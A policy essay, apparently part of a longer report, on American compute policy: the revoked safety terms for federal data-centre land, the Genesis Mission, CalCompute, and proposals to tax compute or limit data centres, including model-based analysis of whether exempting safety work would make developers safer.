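Trump's stated reasons also concern American leadership. In the order, he promises industrial plans to "vault the United States further into the lead" and faster construction through "easing Federal regulatory burdens", and says federal land should serve the "prosperity and security of the American people". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) likewise describes the aim as building quickly and efficiently. The order doesn't explain why the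 evaluation and security terms in particular were removed.

One argument for dropping the conditions is that they applied only on federal land. Developers that disliked them could build on private land, which might have left the federal sites empty. A government that expects its rival to subsidise compute also has a reason to remove anything that slows its own companies. But the case for some condition became stronger in July, because the government was now offering money. A company that receives a federal loan or grant has more to lose by refusing a safety test than one that pays full rent for a federal site.

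### Whether any developer accepted the first terms

No developer had accepted the January terms on Energy Department land when Trump revoked them. The department asked companies for information in April 2025, and in July it chose four of 16 possible sites, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reports that the first requests for proposals came in September, for three of the sites. These sources don't cover the military sites, to which the January order also applied.

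The Department of Energy linked the four sites to lower energy costs and the "global AI race". Their progress since then has been uneven:

- **Savannah River, South Carolina.** In July 2026 the department's nuclear security agency chose Amentum, a contractor, to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply (NNSA (2026) gives the plan).
- **Paducah, Kentucky.** The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at a former uranium plant. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, gives the scale of the investment.
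- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** The department is not accepting the proposals it asked for and has turned to Kentucky and Ohio, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

Two of these projects are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. The South Carolina site would be about the size of New Carlisle, the largest private site. At Foxconn's price of $47 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion would buy about two gigawatts in Kentucky, if that sum includes the chips. The January terms would have covered any frontier model that ran on either site, including a tenant's models. No Chinese voucher or British grant has put a safety condition on that much compute.

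The Kentucky project also shows how much the energy terms would have changed. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes it as a data centre and gas complex. The January order counted a gas plant as clean only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.

The government wrote a safety condition for infrastructure and withdrew it after 190 days, so there is no evidence about how it would have worked. Timing was a large part of the problem, because Biden signed the order less than a week before a president from the other party took office, and any developer that disliked the terms had a good reason to wait. Signed leases would probably have lasted longer, because a contract doesn't normally end when a president revokes the order it was signed under.

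### The Genesis Mission

Trump's main programme for public AI research is the Genesis Mission, which he created by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and aims to speed up science by combining AI with its supercomputers, and later with quantum computers. The challenges it is meant to tackle include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid, detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

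In July 2026 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and the department named the first 278 projects. The department had invited applications in March for $293 million of this kind of funding, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer warn that such short deadlines favour institutions that already have teams, partners and administrative staff.

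Companies supply much of the compute. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits in October. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Microsoft had already offered $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years.

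The pledges are nearly as large as the six-year budget the NAIRR task force wanted. At the March 2026 rental price, $2.4 billion would rent about 117,000 H100s for a year, more than 20 times the pilot's capacity. The real amount of compute will be smaller, since the total includes software and the companies set the value of their own contributions.

The reported terms of access concern whom applicants work with. Large teams had to include a private company to apply for the $293 million, while small teams were only encouraged to. Companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits did. The mission's consortium has more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Burt and Wilkinson describe no requirement to test models for dangerous abilities.

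The Genesis Mission also gives the government less leverage over frontier developers than a subsidy would. In India and South Korea, the state pays for the chips and could refuse to renew the support. Under the Mission, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give compute and tools to public researchers, so a government that threatened to end the arrangement would mostly hurt its own scientists. The companies may gain customers, because researchers who build their work around one company's tools may pay for them after the credits run out.

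The credits probably have little effect on race intensity. They use chips that a company could otherwise have given to paying customers or its own research, which might slow the company slightly in a sold-out market. But $2.4 billion would run one gigawatt for only about three and a half months, and 11 companies share the cost. Most of the stated challenges are scientific, although better tools for weapons design could raise military risks without speeding up the race to build general AI.

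### California's CalCompute

States also have public compute plans. New York's Empire AI gives the state's leading universities shared machines for responsible AI research. California's CalCompute, which would serve start-ups and researchers, is part of the state's effort to make AI safer. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a controversial AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, its sponsors introduced a milder one, SB 53, which included CalCompute. Nagar and Eaves noted in August 2025 that SB 53 gave few details about CalCompute and only set up a commission to study it.

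Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law calls for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cluster that supports safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. The law does not specify whether the cluster's users will have to test their models.

SB 53 places its firmer safety duties directly on frontier developers. The largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, whether or not they use public compute. As under the EU's AI Act, developers can't escape these duties by renting compute elsewhere. A new governor can't cancel them by executive order, because repeal would take another act of the legislature.

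## Proposals to make compute dearer

Public clusters, vouchers and federal sites mostly make compute cheaper or easier to get. In the United States, some politicians and economists now want to make it more expensive. They propose taxes on chips, data centres or AI use, higher electricity charges for data centres, and limits on building new ones.

### Who wants a compute tax, and why

According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, told the Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that people had discussed a compute tax only in "very select circles" half a year earlier. Bill Gates suggested a similar tax in 2017, on robots that replace workers.

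The supporters have different aims:

- Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate who favours a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), wants revenue. He argues that the biggest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they gain, and that the money should go straight to ordinary people.
- Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, is concerned with jobs. He called the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a remark quoted by Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*.
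- Senator Ron Wyden wants data centres to contribute more. In August he proposed a new excise tax on them (a charge on one particular good or activity) and the loss of some federal tax breaks, as Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, reports.

Johnson's aim is the closest to slowing the AI race, but it is not the same. Companies automate work with finished models, while frontier developers race by training new ones, and a tax can slow either automation or training without slowing the other.

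Some plans would raise the price of compute by ending subsidies. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) counts $75 billion in federal tax breaks for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in 2025. Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno would cancel out such state and local incentives with a federal tax equal to 100% of their value (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*).

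### Taxing chips or taxing what they produce

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish two kinds of tax that often go by the same name. One taxes the stock of chips and data centres, so it is a tax on capital. The other taxes the flow of what they produce, such as the tokens a customer buys.

For now, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that consumers buy, exempt businesses, and exempt AI development from any compute tax. They draw on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government able to tax final purchases should generally not tax the things businesses use to make other things. Taxing those inputs pushes companies towards costlier methods, so the economy produces less. Korinek and Lockwood think a compute tax becomes important only at a later stage, when AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of it for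 their own purposes.

This advice suits a government that wants revenue at the lowest economic cost, but it would do little to slow a race, because it leaves the training of new models untaxed. When compute is sold out, a consumer tax might even speed up training, because customers would use fewer tokens and developers could move the freed chips to research. China's model vouchers have the opposite effect, since they draw chips towards customers.

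*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several things a government could tax and how companies might respond. The table applies this comparison to training.

| What the government taxes | Does the tax reach training? | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or other AI services sold | No | Build AI in-house |
| Rented computing time | Only on rented chips | Build its own data centre |
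| Electricity used by data centres | Yes | Compute in another state or country |
| Profits above a threshold | Only indirectly | Report profits elsewhere |

Technical progress also affects these taxes differently. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, gives the example of a company that halves the calculations needed to produce 1,000 tokens. The company would then owe half as much under a tax on calculations, but the same amount under a token tax. A government that wants steady revenue should therefore prefer a token tax. A tax on calculations gives developers another reason to find more efficient algorithms, as China's chip shortage did.

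### What a tax can correct

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate people who bear its costs, and to pay for oversight.

A tax meant to discourage harm should equal the cost that one more unit of the activity imposes on others. Officials can estimate that cost from utility records for strain on a local grid, but they can only guess at it for catastrophic risk. Suppose that running a one-gigawatt site for a year raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The right tax is then $1 billion, about 12% of Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of such a site. If the increase is one in 1,000, the tax should be $10 billion, which would more than double the price of compute, but nobody has the evidence to say which figure is right.

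Faivre and Cen accept that such risks are speculative and hard to quantify. For large, risky models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, which would raise money from the companies that gain most. But these taxes do not make any particular dangerous act more expensive. Companies may also treat a tax as a fee for continuing what they were doing, which matters most where the harm is irreversible.

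Paying for oversight is much easier because it costs far less. NIST received at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 budget and requested $73 million for 2027. A 1% tax on the yearly cost of one one-gigawatt site would raise $85 million. Congress can also pass a tax by simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas ordinary bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Slowing AI or raising money

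In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that the two main aims of an AI tax, slowing AI down and raising money, are in conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

The strength of the conflict depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how much buyers cut back when the price rises. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on compute and sellers add the full tax to the price.

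| Tax rate | Elasticity | Fall in compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 2% | $9.8 billion |
| 10% | 2 | 17% | $8.3 billion |
| 100% | 0.2 | 13% | $87 billion |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | $50 billion |
| 100% | 2 | 75% | $25 billion |
| 300% | 2 | 94% | $19 billion |

If the elasticity of demand for compute is 2, tax revenue peaks at a rate of 100%, and any higher rate slows AI further but raises less. At an elasticity of 0.2, even a 100% tax barely slows AI but raises a lot. At an elasticity of 1, a 100% tax halves the use of compute and still raises half of the original spending, so the goals of slowing AI and raising money conflict only partly. The 2023 model assumes an elasticity close to 1, because its developers spend about the same amount whatever compute costs.

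If leading private systems keep growing 2.7-fold a year, a tax that halved developers' compute would mean they reached any given scale only about eight months later.

In a sold-out market, a tax on compute may not slow AI development at first. In the earlier example of 100 chips that rent for $2 an hour, developers would still pay $2 after a 50-cent tax, and the owners would receive $1.50. The tax slows AI development later, when lower returns lead companies to build fewer data centres.

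The revenue would also be small compared with some of the plans for spending it. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion, as much as running 40 one-gigawatt data centres. Korinek himself said that a compute tax would raise "a little bit of money". Gordon and Patel would rather raise taxes on capital income in general, since investors will probably receive much of the gain from AI in that form.

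### The critics and the replies

Albrecht's main objection to a compute tax is that it would make useful applications more expensive, including drug discovery, medical imaging, weather forecasts and fraud detection. Albrecht also argues that compute may deserve a subsidy, because companies that use and improve it help others who never pay them. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, argues that the United States needs the productivity gains from AI. It notes that official forecasts put American productivity growth at only 1.4% a year until 2035, compared with over 3% in many years of the 1960s.

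A government could respond by exempting each company's first 50 MW, which would spare nearly every hospital and weather service but still tax the frontier developers. Faivre and Cen warn that companies restructure themselves around such thresholds. The argument from Diamond and Mirrlees is also weaker if compute carries a risk of disaster, because their result concerns the best way to raise revenue and leaves out harm to bystanders. Albrecht concedes that Johnson may be right if the goal is simply less AI.

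A second objection is that developers would move. By Epoch AI's figures, a 10% tax would cost a one-gigawatt site $850 million a year, which would be a strong incentive to build elsewhere. ITIF reports that AI companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a data-centre hub. ITIF argues that the tax would weaken American leadership without slowing AI worldwide.

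There are two partial replies. Ramzanali's list includes a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which would apply to American chips sent to data centres abroad but not to Huawei's chips. Faivre and Cen suggest that countries coordinate their taxes. Otherwise, the taxing country slows down alone, which makes its rival more likely to win.

Albrecht also doubts that legislators can define compute. A narrow definition would let companies relabel their work, and a broad one would tax everything with a processor. This objection is strongest against taxes on "AI compute" and much weaker against a tax on all the electricity a data centre uses, which a meter can measure.

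Some critics reject the fear behind the proposals, that AI will reduce tax revenue. ITIF calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, and it has fallen by only about 0.1 per cent a year over the past 73 years. But past trends are a poor guide to an economy in which AI can do most work, so ITIF's calculation is a better argument against introducing a tax today than against preparing one.

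### Charging data centres more for power

Virginia has enacted the first American tax of this kind. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use from July 2026 to June 2028, whether they buy the power or generate it themselves. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds any excess in proportion to what each operator paid.

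At the average power price Epoch AI uses, the tax would raise the price of electricity by 13%, but a one-gigawatt site would pay only about $78 million a year in tax, or 0.9% of its total cost. In the 2023 model with β = 0.5, this added cost would lower a developer's performance by about 0.5%.

The cap weakens the tax further as the industry grows. Operators reach the $600 million cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which is roughly what eight one-gigawatt sites use. If they used twice as much, the refund would cut the effective rate to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). An exemption from a 1% sales tax on $30 billion of equipment would be worth nearly four years of the power tax.

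Virginia's new tax on data centre power use raised about $26 million in its first two months, while officials had expected about $100 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). Operators can't have cut their power use by three quarters in that time, so slow collection or an overly high forecast is a likelier explanation. The revenue already helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians, which could give the state a stake in having more data centres built (Yancey, 2026, *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*).

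In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered the utility AEP Ohio to write special terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025). A large new site must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). A company that reserves 1,000 MW and needs only 500 pays for 850. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement on these terms.

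Before the change, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30,000 MW, which E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* puts at about three times New York City's peak demand. Once the terms applied, developers asked for formal studies of 13,023 MW and signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

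The 81% fall is in requests rather than construction. AEP Ohio says the terms filtered out speculative projects, many of which might never have gone ahead, though critics quoted in the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) are not persuaded that the terms work. A frontier developer that uses all the power it reserves pays nothing extra and may gain from a shorter queue. The terms are harder on newcomers. According to the law firm Vorys, the increased collateral requirements fall on companies without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves. If such charges kept weaker developers out, the race would have fewer competitors, which usually lowers the risk in the models.

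Congress has considered a national rule that would make data centres pay for grid upgrades. The House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which contains such a rule, by 417 votes to 3 (Hale 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). In the same month, a Democratic senator blocked a bill with the same aim (Weaver 2026, *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*). By October, lawmakers were combining new costs and restrictions with faster construction of energy infrastructure (Harder 2026, *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*). That combination could speed up the AI race if it brought grid connections sooner.

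### Limits on new data centres

New York has used rationing instead. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a halt of up to a year on new data centres that need more than 50 MW, while the state writes environmental and grid rules. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) describes it as the first statewide halt and reports that 14 state legislatures have introduced bills to restrict data centres. Maine's legislature approved a halt earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

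New York's data center moratorium stops $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). At Foxconn's price of $47 billion per gigawatt, that is about 200 MW, a fifth of the New Carlisle site in Indiana. Developers can build in another state, but their threat to leave gets weaker as more states restrict or tax data centers. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that Virginia's Senate Democrats bet on this when they pushed for their tax.

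A national limit could slow the race much more, but it would help the companies that already own data centres. Suppose a limit and a tax both cut the compute in use from 100 units to 90, and rents rise from $2.00 to $2.22. Existing owners would keep the extra 22 cents under the limit, while under the tax the government would get it and could spend it on safety research.

### A slower race is not always a safer one

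In the 2023 model, a uniform compute tax always makes developers race less hard, but it makes each of them safer only if θ > α/β, meaning that better systems are hard enough to make safe. If the tax doubles the price of compute and β = 0.5, every developer's performance falls by 29%. If the cost of safety also grows as slowly as Canale measured for attacks on a spam filter, a developer that was 90% safe becomes 88.7% safe, because it buys half as much compute for safety too.

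The tax could still reduce the total danger by giving safety researchers more time or by driving out weak competitors. In the 2026 model, its effect on the risk depends instead on the number of firms. A government that taxed compute without knowing which situation it was in would not know whether the tax would raise or lower the risk.

### Exempting safety work

A government could tax only the compute that developers use to make systems more capable. The 2023 model then gives a much more favourable result:

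1. A uniform tax that doubles the price roughly halves both capability compute and safety compute.
2. If safety work is exempt, capability compute still halves, but safety compute stays the same.
3. Each developer then applies the same safety work to a less capable system. This makes it safer whenever θ is above zero, a far easier condition than θ > α/β.

The table shows a developer's chance of causing no disaster, starting from 90%, when the tax doubles the price and α = β = 0.5.

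| θ | Uniform tax | Safety work exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| 1.5 | 91.5% | 93.8% |

Performance falls by 29% in every row, so the exemption does not affect speed. As safety improved, developers would shift a little money back to capability, which would shrink but not reverse the gains in the last column. Unlike an offer of cheap compute, the tax also applies to developers that do not want to take part, unless they move abroad.

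Because safety research is exempt from the tax, every developer would want to call its work safety research. Before the tax, a developer with a budget of 100 might use 90 units of compute for capability and 10 for safety. With the tax, it can afford 45 units for capability, plus 45 in tax, and 10 for safety. If it labels everything as safety work, it pays no tax and can go back to 90 units for capability.

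Penalties for falsely claiming that compute was used for safety research would have to be heavy. If auditors catch one false claim in ten, cheating pays unless those caught owe the unpaid tax plus a penalty of at least nine times that amount. Auditors would also struggle to prove a claim false, since much safety research improves capability too. Faivre and Cen count existing tax audits as an advantage of taxation, but inspectors used to checking invoices and electricity meters would have to judge what a training run was for.

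Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on a safety benchmark. Inspectors would then not have to classify research, but Faivre and Cen warn that companies could pass the test without changing the underlying risk much. South Korea's contest raised the same worry about training models to the test. Albrecht adds that lobbyists target each exemption.

Exempting a fixed quarter of every developer's compute from the tax would be easy to administer, but it would give developers above that allowance no new reason to choose safety. They would pay the same tax on an extra unit of compute whether they used it for safety or for capability.

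The government could instead tax all compute and spend the revenue on safety research outside the companies. A 1% tax on a one-gigawatt site would pay for about 10 MW of compute at a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no commercial model to train. Auditors would not have to classify any company's research. But developers would pay the tax on their own safety work too, so at higher rates they would do less of it. The public research would also help only if developers adopted the results.
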